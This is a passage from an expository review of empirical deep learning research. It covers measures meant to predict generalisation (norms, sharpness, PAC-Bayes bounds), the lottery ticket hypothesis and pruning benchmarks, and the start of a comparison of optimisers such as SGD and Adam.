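Explicit regularisation, meaning anything added to training to discourage memorising, didn't explain the difference either. Weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels by only 0.3 points, and the network generalised fairly well even without any such technique.

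These counterexamples refute the idea that architecture alone determines the generalisation gap, even though they come from only two datasets. They led researchers to look for measures that also depend on the weights a network learns.

### Norms, margins, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Most of the candidates belong to one of four families.

**Norms** measure the size of the weights. The simplest is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root:

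path norm = √( Σ over paths Π over weights on the path w² )

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Some theoretical bounds multiply these factors across all layers.

**Margins** measure how far the training examples are from the boundary between two classes. A common version takes the network's output for the correct class and subtracts its highest output for any other class. The larger the margin, the smaller the generalisation gap should be.

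**Sharpness** measures how fast the training loss L rises when someone perturbs the weights w. The average and worst-case versions are

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with random noise δ

S_max = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ no longer than ρ

One idea is that a network at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, should also be little affected by the small differences between training and test data.

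**PAC-Bayes bounds** combine size and sharpness. Choose a reference point w₀ before seeing the data, such as zero, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights. Apart from a small logarithmic term, the bound is

test error ≤ training error + √( ‖w − w₀‖² / (4σ²n) )

where both errors are averages over the noise. A flat network tolerates a larger σ before its training error rises, which makes the last term smaller. With 50,000 training images, that term exceeds 1 once the distance ‖w − w₀‖ is more than about 447σ, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Most bounds for real networks are this loose, so researchers usually ask only whether they rank networks correctly.

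Many of these measures can change when a network's weights are rescaled, even if the function it computes stays the same. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same function. If the input and the correct output are both 1 and the loss is the squared error, the total curvature of the loss is 2(w₁² + w₂²). This is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second, so the same function appears fifty times sharper. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in deep networks with rectifiers, a common type of unit, such rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. Adaptive sharpness corrects for this by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size, so it is the same for both pairs in the example.

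### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Until 2019, researchers who proposed a measure for predicting generalisation usually tested it on a handful of networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on the same large set of networks.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven hyperparameters: depth, width, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, batch size (the number of images per weight update) and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training). With three values of each, this gave 3⁷, or 2,187, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Five repetitions and one run on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, brought the total above 10,000. The study stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise differences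 in that loss would have predicted much of the gap between training and test accuracy.

For each measure, Jiang and colleagues first calculated Kendall's tau between its ranking of the networks and the ranking by gap. This number can be misleading because depth had a large effect on the gap and, with three depths, two-thirds of all pairs of networks differ in depth. They calculated that a measure based only on depth, with networks of equal depth ordered at random, would still reach a tau of 0.36.

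They therefore also compared networks that differ in just one hyperparameter. For depth, they calculated tau within each group of three networks that differ only in depth, then averaged over all 729 groups. They did the same for the other six hyperparameters and called the average of the seven results Ψ (psi). The measure based only on depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

| Measure | Tau, all networks | Ψ | Depth only | Dropout only | Width only |
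|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.24 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | 0.13 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
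| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The path norm's tau (0.37) is barely higher than depth's (0.36), but its Ψ of 0.31 shows that it also contains information about the other hyperparameters.

The spectral bound should rise with the generalisation gap, but it fell as the gap rose for every one of the seven hyperparameters. The distance from the starting weights was also negatively correlated with the gap, contrary to theories that networks generalise better when they stay near their starting point. Dropout is part of the reason, because it usually reduces the gap but increases several of the norms.

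Sharpness relative to weight size did best, and its correlation with the generalisation gap was positive for all seven hyperparameters. If there are no ties, its Ψ of 0.52 means it ranked about 76% of the controlled pairs correctly. That is about as good as ranking the networks by their true gap after adding random errors of two percentage points, which gave a Ψ of 0.49.

The networks were all much alike. Jiang and colleagues list among their limitations that they used two image datasets and relatively small convolutional networks, which don't reflect the models used in production. Earlier in the paper, however, they write that the SVHN results and the repeated runs suggest that their observations capture "general behaviors of image classification tasks", a claim for which two datasets of small images are weak evidence.

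### The worst case instead of the average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging in Ψ. It argues that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover, and that an average can hide settings where the theory fails completely.

An invented example shows the difference. The table gives the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank wrongly after each of five changes:

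| Change | Measure P | Measure Q |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many training images | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| From 2 to 3 layers | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Twice the width | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| From 4 to 5 layers | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.34** |
| **Worst case** | **1.00** | **0.40** |

P has a better average than Q. It scores 0.52 on Ψ, which is one minus twice the error, the same as the best measure in the earlier study. But P is wrong every time about a fifth layer, so whatever it measures can't be the general reason why networks generalise. Q is a weak predictor in all five cases, but it does better than chance in each.

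Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different depths, widths, learning rates and training set sizes. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, using ten seeds per setting, and discarded pairs in which the difference in the generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from noise. For each of 24 measures meant to predict the gap, they then looked for the pair on which it was wrong most often. Every measure was wrong for all the seeds on at least one pair.

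How the measures failed depended on what changed. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some norm-based bounds increased with the amount of data when the generalisation gap shrank. No measure robustly predicted the effect of depth or width. Some PAC-Bayes measures did well for certain changes in depth, such as from three layers to four, but failed for others, such as from four to five. For width, there was little to predict, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings remained after the noisy ones were removed.

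The results also depended on the dataset. Several measures were quite robust in 90% of the settings on SVHN alone, but none was when CIFAR-10 was included, so a paper that used only SVHN could have reported considerable success.

The worst case is a harsh standard, because a single bad setting determines it and adding settings can never improve it. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the error each measure stayed below in 90% of settings. Someone who wants a rough guide for choosing between networks may reasonably prefer the average. The worst case is more informative for a claim about why networks generalise, because it shows where the explanation fails.

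Even the two studies' average results for depth disagree. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted its effect on CIFAR-10 very well, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most networks in the first study had dropout and none in the second did. The studies also used different hyperparameter ranges and treated noise differently. So a finding based on more than 2,000 networks did not hold when researchers chose the networks differently, even though both studies used CIFAR-10.

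### Sharpness on ImageNet and in language models

Sharpness was the most promising measure in the 2019 study, but almost all the evidence for it came from small convolutional networks and small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent models. They checked whether it correctly ranks models by how well they generalise, and separately whether at least the flattest models generalise well. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, which should make prediction easier.

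Their first group was 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were real differences to predict. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on whether they first put the models' outputs on a common scale. Where it was negative, the flattest models tended to make the most errors.

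The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which did best on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet's Rendition, Sketch and Adversarial variants, flatter models consistently did worse.

The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, so a low correlation with sharpness there means little. But on one set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness still didn't predict them, with correlations never exceeding 0.04.

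Unlike the earlier tests, those by Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly predicted test error rather than the gap between training and test error, and their ImageNet models didn't fit the training data completely. So they also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of image alteration, flatter networks had lower test errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the correlation was weak even among networks trained with the same kinds of alteration.

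This helps reconcile the results with those of Jiang and colleagues, who trained all their networks without altered images. So they studied only one of these groups, where the correlation holds for convolutional networks. Their result is probably correct for such networks but doesn't extend to a mixture of training methods.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also suggest that the learning rate may explain these results. In their experiments, a higher learning rate led to flatter networks. It often improves generalisation too when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy go together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features the model learned earlier, and flatness then goes with worse results on unusual images. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 and CLIP results, although the CLIP experiments don't isolate the learning rate from other settings.

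They also worked out a simple case in which the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. In a linear model where each coefficient is a product of two weights, and with a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. For the solution (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), average sharpness is 2 and worst-case sharpness is 0.5. Average sharpness is lower for solutions with few non-zero coefficients, which suit data in which few inputs matter, while worst-case sharpness is lower for solutions with evenly spread coefficients.

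### Attempts at repair

One response is that researchers measured the sharpness of transformers incorrectly. A transformer relates parts of its input using the product of two weight matrices. If we multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse, the product and the model's predictions stay the same. Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling single weights but not for this much larger family of changes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) defines a "geodesic" sharpness that corrects for all of them, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation for large image and language transformers. We therefore can't safely conclude from the 2023 results that every form of sharpness is useless for transformers.

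Researchers can also measure sharpness separately in each layer. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) studied models whose weights lie between those of the original CLIP and a fine-tuned version. Overall sharpness did not predict how well these models performed on unfamiliar images, but layer-wise sharpness predicted this better.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, instead treat sharpness and complexity as a pair. They predict that a network that is both flatter and less complex than another will have the smaller generalisation gap, and count how often this fails. When the two measures disagree, they make no prediction. They also use larger perturbations than usual. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, with the parameter norm as the complexity measure, this reduced the failure rate from 49.5%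 to 3.4%.

Their most reliable complexity measure was the function norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. Combined with average sharpness at the larger scale, it failed in 31% of predictions for a Wide ResNet without normalisation layers on CIFAR-100, but in at most 13% in every other single setting. The failure rate was between 2% and 7% when they pooled networks from different architectures, optimisers or datasets.

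This is the most encouraging large test so far, but most of the networks were convolutional, and the main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The failure rate also does not cover pairs on which the two measures disagree. Finally, Cheng and colleagues define the gap by loss instead of accuracy. Large outputs increase the usual loss from a wrong answer, so the function norm may partly predict how confident a network's mistakes are rather than how many it makes.

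Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST. On small training sets, changing only the optimiser lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and changing the new optimiser's learning rate raised it again, while the test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was more stable but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three differ greatly. A different bound, based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, ranked the three datasets correctly but can't reflect the optimiser's effects. These examples also use small image datasets, so they don't show how often the measures fail.

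*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) provides another counterexample, from modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). On such tasks, some networks memorise the training examples long before they learn the rule. On its own, a training method that seeks flat minima produced very flat networks that still only memorised, so flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. Weight decay led networks to generalise with or without that method. The method did speed up generalisation when combined with weight decay, so a quantity can be useful in training without explaining why networks generalise.

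Whether flatness predicts how well a fine-tuned language model generalises depends on what "generalise" means. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when choosing the learning rate and batch size, flatness gives no useful information about quality on the trained task beyond what the loss already gives. Flatter models tended to keep more of their general ability, but sharper ones tended to score higher on the task itself. The correlations with sharpness were modest, at −0.19 for an instruction-following test and 0.34 for the task score.

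Some new studies still use small image datasets and a few simple networks. *Flatness After All?* (2025) evaluates measures based on the curvature of the loss with two perceptrons and a three-layer convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Mouton, who found that margins predict generalisation in some settings but not others, also used only tiny images and small networks, and left out ResNets because of the computation they require.

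No known measure reliably ranks networks by how well they will generalise across architectures, datasets and training methods. The evidence does support the narrower claim that adaptive sharpness is a useful guide among convolutional networks trained in similar ways on small images. Of the two most promising improvements, pairs of measures have been tested mainly on small networks, and geodesic sharpness on large transformers. A useful next step would be to test both on the same ImageNet and language models, with the definitions and perturbation sizes fixed in advance, and to report results for the worst setting as well as the average.

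## The lottery ticket hypothesis and neural network pruning

Like the work on sharpness, the lottery ticket hypothesis began with small image datasets and changed when researchers tested it on larger ones. It concerns pruning, the removal of weights from a neural network. People usually train the full network, remove the weights closest to zero, and train the rest a little longer. This can eliminate 90% of the weights with no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because they still have to train the full network first. When researchers trained the pruned network from scratch, its accuracy was lower.

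In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that these small networks failed because they started from the wrong weights. They hypothesized that a dense network (one with all its connections) contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match it when trained alone, provided the subnetwork starts from the weights it had before the full network was trained. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw good starting weights.

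More formally, let θ₀ be the random starting weights, and let m be a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to remove. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask, written m ⊙ θ₀, gives the subnetwork's starting weights. Suppose the full network reaches test accuracy a after j training steps. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask with few ones for which the subnetwork reaches accuracy a′ ≥ a in j′ ≤ j steps.

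For any one network, the lottery ticket hypothesis means that a winning ticket exists in it, but Frankle and Carbin propose that this is true of dense networks in general, which needs much broader evidence.

### The procedure and the first results

Frankle and Carbin search for winning tickets by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
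3. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically the 20% with the smallest absolute values.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough.

After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so 15 rounds leave about 3.5%. Each round is a complete training run.

As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. If only the pattern of connections mattered, these networks should have done just as well.

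Frankle and Carbin began with a version of LeNet, a perceptron with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and with three convolutional networks, which had two, four and six convolutional layers. For each network, the table shows the largest gain in test accuracy that pruning gave over the full network and the share of weights left at that point.

| Network | Dataset | Weights in full network | Largest gain (points) | Weights left |
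|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | 0.3 | 13.5% |
| Conv-2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 3.4 | 4.6% |
| Conv-4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 3.5 | 11.1% |
| Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 3.3 | 26.4% |

LeNet kept its original accuracy until only about 3% of its weights were left, and the convolutional networks exceeded their original accuracy down to 2%. The winning tickets also learned faster than the full networks. When the pruned LeNet was given new starting weights, it began to lose accuracy with 21% of its weights remaining. At that size, it was half a percentage point less accurate than the winning ticket and took 2.5 times as long to train.

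Two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, VGG-19 and a small residual network, produced no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1. The original starting weights were no better than new ones. VGG-19 has 20 million weights. Frankle and Carbin called the residual network, in which some connections skip over layers, ResNet-18, but it was actually ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights compared with ResNet-18's 11 million.

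Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in ResNet-20 when they lowered the learning rate to 0.01, but the best of these reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network at the usual rate. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, also helped them find tickets in VGG-19 that kept as little as 1.5% of its weights. For ResNet-20, they had to combine warmup with a lower peak rate.

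Frankle and Carbin report these difficulties and list the lack of larger datasets as a limitation. Changing the architecture on CIFAR-10 was enough to expose a problem with the general claim before anyone had tried ImageNet. If they had tested only LeNet and the three simple convolutional networks, they would have succeeded on all four and seen no sign of the problem.

### Resetting to a later point

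In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested three networks on ImageNet. When they reset the surviving weights to their starting values, the subnetworks did no better than randomly pruned ones. They then reset the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training instead, which they call rewinding.

With rewinding to a point between 3.5% and 6.6% of the way through training, pruning could remove 70% of the weights of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and 50% of those of SqueezeNet, without reducing accuracy. The hypothesis was therefore revised to predict a matching subnetwork at some step k early in training, not necessarily at step 0.

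The same team compared the original and revised procedures more fully in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019). The table gives percentage test accuracies for the original procedure, which resets weights to their values at step 0. The pruned networks are very sparse, and the number of remaining weights varies from row to row.

| Network and dataset | Learning rate | Full network | Pruned, original starting weights | Pruned, new starting weights |
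|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | usual | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | usual | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | low | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | warmup | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | usual | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | low | 91.7 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | warmup | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | usual | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
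| Inception-v3, ImageNet | usual | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

At the usual learning rate, the original procedure works only on MNIST. The low rate and warmup make it work on CIFAR-10, but for ResNet-20 they also lower the full network's accuracy by two to three points. Rewinding avoids this loss because it works at the usual learning rate. The pruned networks matched the full ones after rewinding to about 1% to 2% of the way through training on CIFAR-10, and to about 4% to 6% on ImageNet.

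To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at step k and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders. They then measured the test error of networks whose weights lie on a straight line between the two results:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1

The instability is the highest error along this line minus the average error of its two ends. If it is below two percentage points, the network counts as stable, meaning that the order of the images no longer affects which region of weights training reaches.

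Of the full networks, only LeNet was stable from the start. In the main comparison at high sparsity, the pruned networks matched the accuracy of the full ones only when the pruned networks were stable. The low learning rate and warmup, which Frankle and Carbin had chosen because they produced winning tickets, also made the pruned networks stable. Stability is not enough by itself, because ResNet-20 never matched its full accuracy with fewer than about 13% of its weights, however late the rewinding point. The experiments also don't show that stability causes the success, since something else early in training could produce both. But the explanation uses one measurement to cover the successes and failures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

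The amount of pruning explains another disagreement. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the starting weights don't matter, which was true in the range they tested. Frankle and colleagues show that this holds for VGG-19 with up to about 80% of its weights removed. Beyond that, when the network is trained with warmup, new starting weights begin to fail, while the original ones still work with up to 99% removed.

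ImageNet networks may still have winning tickets at the start of training that magnitude pruning fails to find. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each weight a score, adjusted the scores instead of the weights during training, and kept the weights with the highest scores. In a wide ResNet-50 with random weights, they found a subnetwork that matches the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

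Other researchers later proved that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network, as *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts. So a form of the existence claim is true for such networks. The theorem doesn't show that networks of ordinary size are large enough, and ResNet-34 is an easier target than a fully trained wide ResNet-50. The disputed claim is the narrower one that pruning by weight magnitude finds good subnetworks and that they are good because of their original starting weights.

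### Undertrained networks as an easy target

A pruned network can match the full network either because it is good or because the full network is poorly trained. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, separated these cases by testing each network at a range of learning rates. They distinguish two kinds of ticket:

- A **jackpot ticket** comes within a small margin of the full network at its best learning rate (0.5 points on CIFAR-10).
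- A **secondary prize ticket** matches the full network only at the same, less suitable learning rate.

Both kinds must also clearly beat the same subnetwork with new starting weights, and a small dense network with the same number of weights.

Ma and colleagues tested five architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two on both Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version with 200 classes) and ImageNet. They found no clear jackpot ticket in any of the 14 combinations, though MobileNet-v1 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 were borderline. On CIFAR-10, three residual networks and MobileNet-v1 had secondary prize tickets. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 and ResNet-32 had them, but MobileNet-v1 and VGG-16 didn't. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, neither ResNet-18 nor ResNet-50 had a clear ticket of either kind. The results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 are unclear, because the summary table lists no ticket but the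 text mentions some at very high sparsity.

The learning rate affected how much accuracy ResNet-20 lost on CIFAR-10 when 91.4% of its weights were removed. At a rate of 0.01, the full network reached 90.3% accuracy and the best pruned network reached 89.7%. At 0.1, the full network improved to 92.4%, but the best pruned network fell to 87.4%. The higher rate widened the gap from 0.6 points to 5.0. The best pruned network at either rate was still 2.7 points below the best full network.

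Ma and colleagues explain this by how much the weights change during training. They measure the overlap between the largest 10% of weights before training and the largest 10% afterwards. If the two groups were unrelated, the overlap would be about 10%. With a small learning rate it is higher, because weights change slowly and many that start large stay large. Pruning then partly selects weights that were large at the start, so the starting values contain useful information about the mask. With a large learning rate, the final sizes depend little on the starting sizes, and new random weights do about as well as the original ones.

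The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others. A low learning rate also made pruned networks more stable in experiments by Frankle and colleagues, so the two accounts may describe the same effect. Frankle and Carbin had found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights, so they did not simply start close to their final values.

The jackpot standard is demanding, and a slightly wider margin would turn the borderline cases into successes. It is still the right standard for anyone who hopes to replace a full network with a small one, because it explicitly compares the small network with the full network trained at its best learning rate, which is what they would otherwise use. Secondary prize tickets are evidence that starting weights can matter, but not that sparse training from the start can replace normal training.

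Ma and colleagues also found that the best pruning procedure depends on the dataset and architecture. On the CIFAR datasets, residual networks generally did better when pruned repeatedly than when pruned all at once. This advantage largely disappeared when the team removed the skip connections from ResNet-32 and changed nothing else. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, pruning all at once was better, even for residual networks. Someone who had studied ResNets only on CIFAR would therefore have recommended the worse procedure for ImageNet. Rewinding, by contrast, consistently improved accuracy in their tests.

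The original experiments found a real effect but gave a wrong picture of when it occurs. The starting weights had a special role only in small networks trained at low learning rates, but the broader idea that a sparse subnetwork can complete most of training by itself held on ImageNet. Frankle and colleagues developed rewinding largely on CIFAR-10, using architectures and learning rates for which the original method failed.

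### Pruning methods that nobody compared

The lottery ticket experiments at least used a common procedure. Most pruning papers propose a new way to choose which weights to remove, and readers want to know which works best. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz, Frankle and Guttag (2020) tried to find out from 81 papers and concluded that they couldn't.

The 81 papers used 49 datasets and 132 architectures in 195 combinations. The most common combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in 22 papers. The chance that two papers picked at random both report results on it is (22 × 21) / (81 × 80), or about 7%. Three of the six most common combinations used MNIST. Only 37 papers reported any result on the four most common combinations that didn't use MNIST.

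More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. Dozens of methods never appeared as a comparison in any later paper. Most papers used at most three combinations of dataset and architecture, not counting MNIST, and usually tested only one level of pruning on each.

Pruning papers tested many combinations of dataset and architecture, but few papers shared one. This is the opposite of the problem in earlier sections, where too many papers relied on the same few datasets. If one paper tests method A on CIFAR-10 and another tests method B on ImageNet, the difference between their scores reflects both the method and the dataset, and no statistical model can separate the two effects without a combination that both papers used.

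Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks themselves, with the same code throughout. Two of their methods were:

- **Layerwise magnitude**, which removes the smallest weights within each layer.
- **Global gradient**, which multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes the weights with the smallest products anywhere in the network.

On CIFAR-10, global gradient consistently won with a small VGG network, but layerwise magnitude consistently won with ResNet-56.

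The ranking of methods also depended on details that papers often leave out. Global magnitude pruning clearly beat layerwise magnitude pruning on one copy of ResNet-56 but roughly tied with it on another copy trained with a different learning rate. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the global methods were more accurate at a given number of weights, but the layerwise methods were more accurate at a given number of arithmetic operations. In one setting, changing the random seed lowered the accuracy from 88% to 61%.

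Some findings held across the literature. Pruning can greatly shrink networks with little or no loss of accuracy, and many methods beat random pruning when a large share of the weights is removed. Switching to a better architecture usually helped more than pruning. These differences are broad, whereas papers often disagree about the best method over gaps of less than one percentage point.

Blalock and colleagues recommend testing on at least three combinations of dataset and architecture, including large modern ones, and add that "MNIST and toy models do not count". They also ask for at least five levels of pruning, identical code for all methods, and means with standard deviations. The literature has since grown, and in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) count more than three thousand pruning papers from 2020 to 2024.

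### Recent results and language models

Researchers still use the hypothesis in its revised form. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) quotes the original wording but adds that deeper networks need rewinding to an early epoch. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, also treat rewinding as necessary for deeper models. They describe how to search efficiently for tickets near the start of training as an open problem.

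One pruning method learns the whole mask at once instead of scoring each weight separately. With 1.44% of its weights left, a ResNet-20 pruned this way reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 320 epochs. Iterative pruning with rewinding reached 80.9% but took 3,058 epochs. Both networks are more than ten points below the usual accuracy of a full ResNet-20, so neither is a winning ticket in the original sense. The method also starts from the weights at epoch 7.5 rather than the random initial weights.

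Other recent results cast doubt on individual steps of the procedure. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reports that resetting the weights only once at the end, instead of between pruning rounds, yields better tickets for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. For ResNet-18 and VGG-11, pruned networks with new starting weights, or with the mask randomly rearranged within each layer, did about as well as the winning ticket, so the number of weights kept in each layer seems to matter more than which ones are kept. For a small vision transformer, the winning ticket had a much larger advantage.

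In research on language models, "initial weights" often means pretrained weights rather than random ones. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), a study of Bengali, uses a definition in which a winning ticket starts from BERT's pretrained weights. BERT has already learned a great deal from text at that point, so success shows that the model can be pruned before it is adapted to a task, but not that a sparse language model could learn from scratch.

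In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) move further from the original claim. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a program's check of the answers. In each run they trained a random 1% of the parameters and froze the rest at their pretrained values. They tried 20 random subsets on each of several tasks, and nearly all matched or beat training every parameter. Any two subsets had almost no parameters in common, as expected from random selection.

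This is nearly the opposite of the original finding that the choice of weights mattered a great deal. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions, so almost any large enough subset of parameters can produce the change. They estimated about 44 such directions for one model and task. Performance stayed close to that of full training when as few as about 0.05% of the parameters were trained, and fell sharply at 0.01%.

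The frozen 99% of the parameters still contribute to every answer, so these models are no smaller, and the result doesn't contradict the earlier work on pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues also saw more training runs collapse than with full training. Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics problems and sorting names. The 20 subsets are good evidence that the choice of parameters hardly matters in those settings, but they provide little evidence about larger models or other kinds of training.

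## Comparing optimisers on image classifiers and on wider workloads

In the lottery ticket experiments, whether a pruned network matched the full one could depend on the learning rate. The learning rate is a setting of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that researchers have proposed well over a hundred optimisers and usually report clear benefits, yet most people never use them. Which optimiser performs best in a comparison depends on the dataset, the architecture and how well the researchers tuned each optimiser.

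### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of training examples and moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction. SGD with momentum also keeps a running sum v of earlier gradients:

v ← γv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

Here η is the learning rate and γ is usually about 0.9. While the gradient keeps the same sign, v grows to about ten times g. When the sign alternates, the gradients mostly cancel.

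Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√s + ε)

Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. AdamW, the standard version for language models, adds weight decay.

Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has one of 0.1. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so both weights move by about η. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step like this are called adaptive.

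If we now set ε to 1,000 and multiply η by 1,000, √s hardly affects the result. Adam then moves the first weight 99 times as far as the second, almost exactly as SGD with momentum would. Adam can therefore approximate momentum, and momentum becomes plain SGD when γ is zero. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) calls these inclusion relationships. They mean that a perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than perfectly tuned momentum, though a real search may not find the right settings.

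### The 2017 case against adaptive optimisers

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, reported that adaptive optimisers generalise worse than SGD, even when they fit the training data equally well or better. They compared the optimisers on four tasks, three of them using LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence one element at a time.

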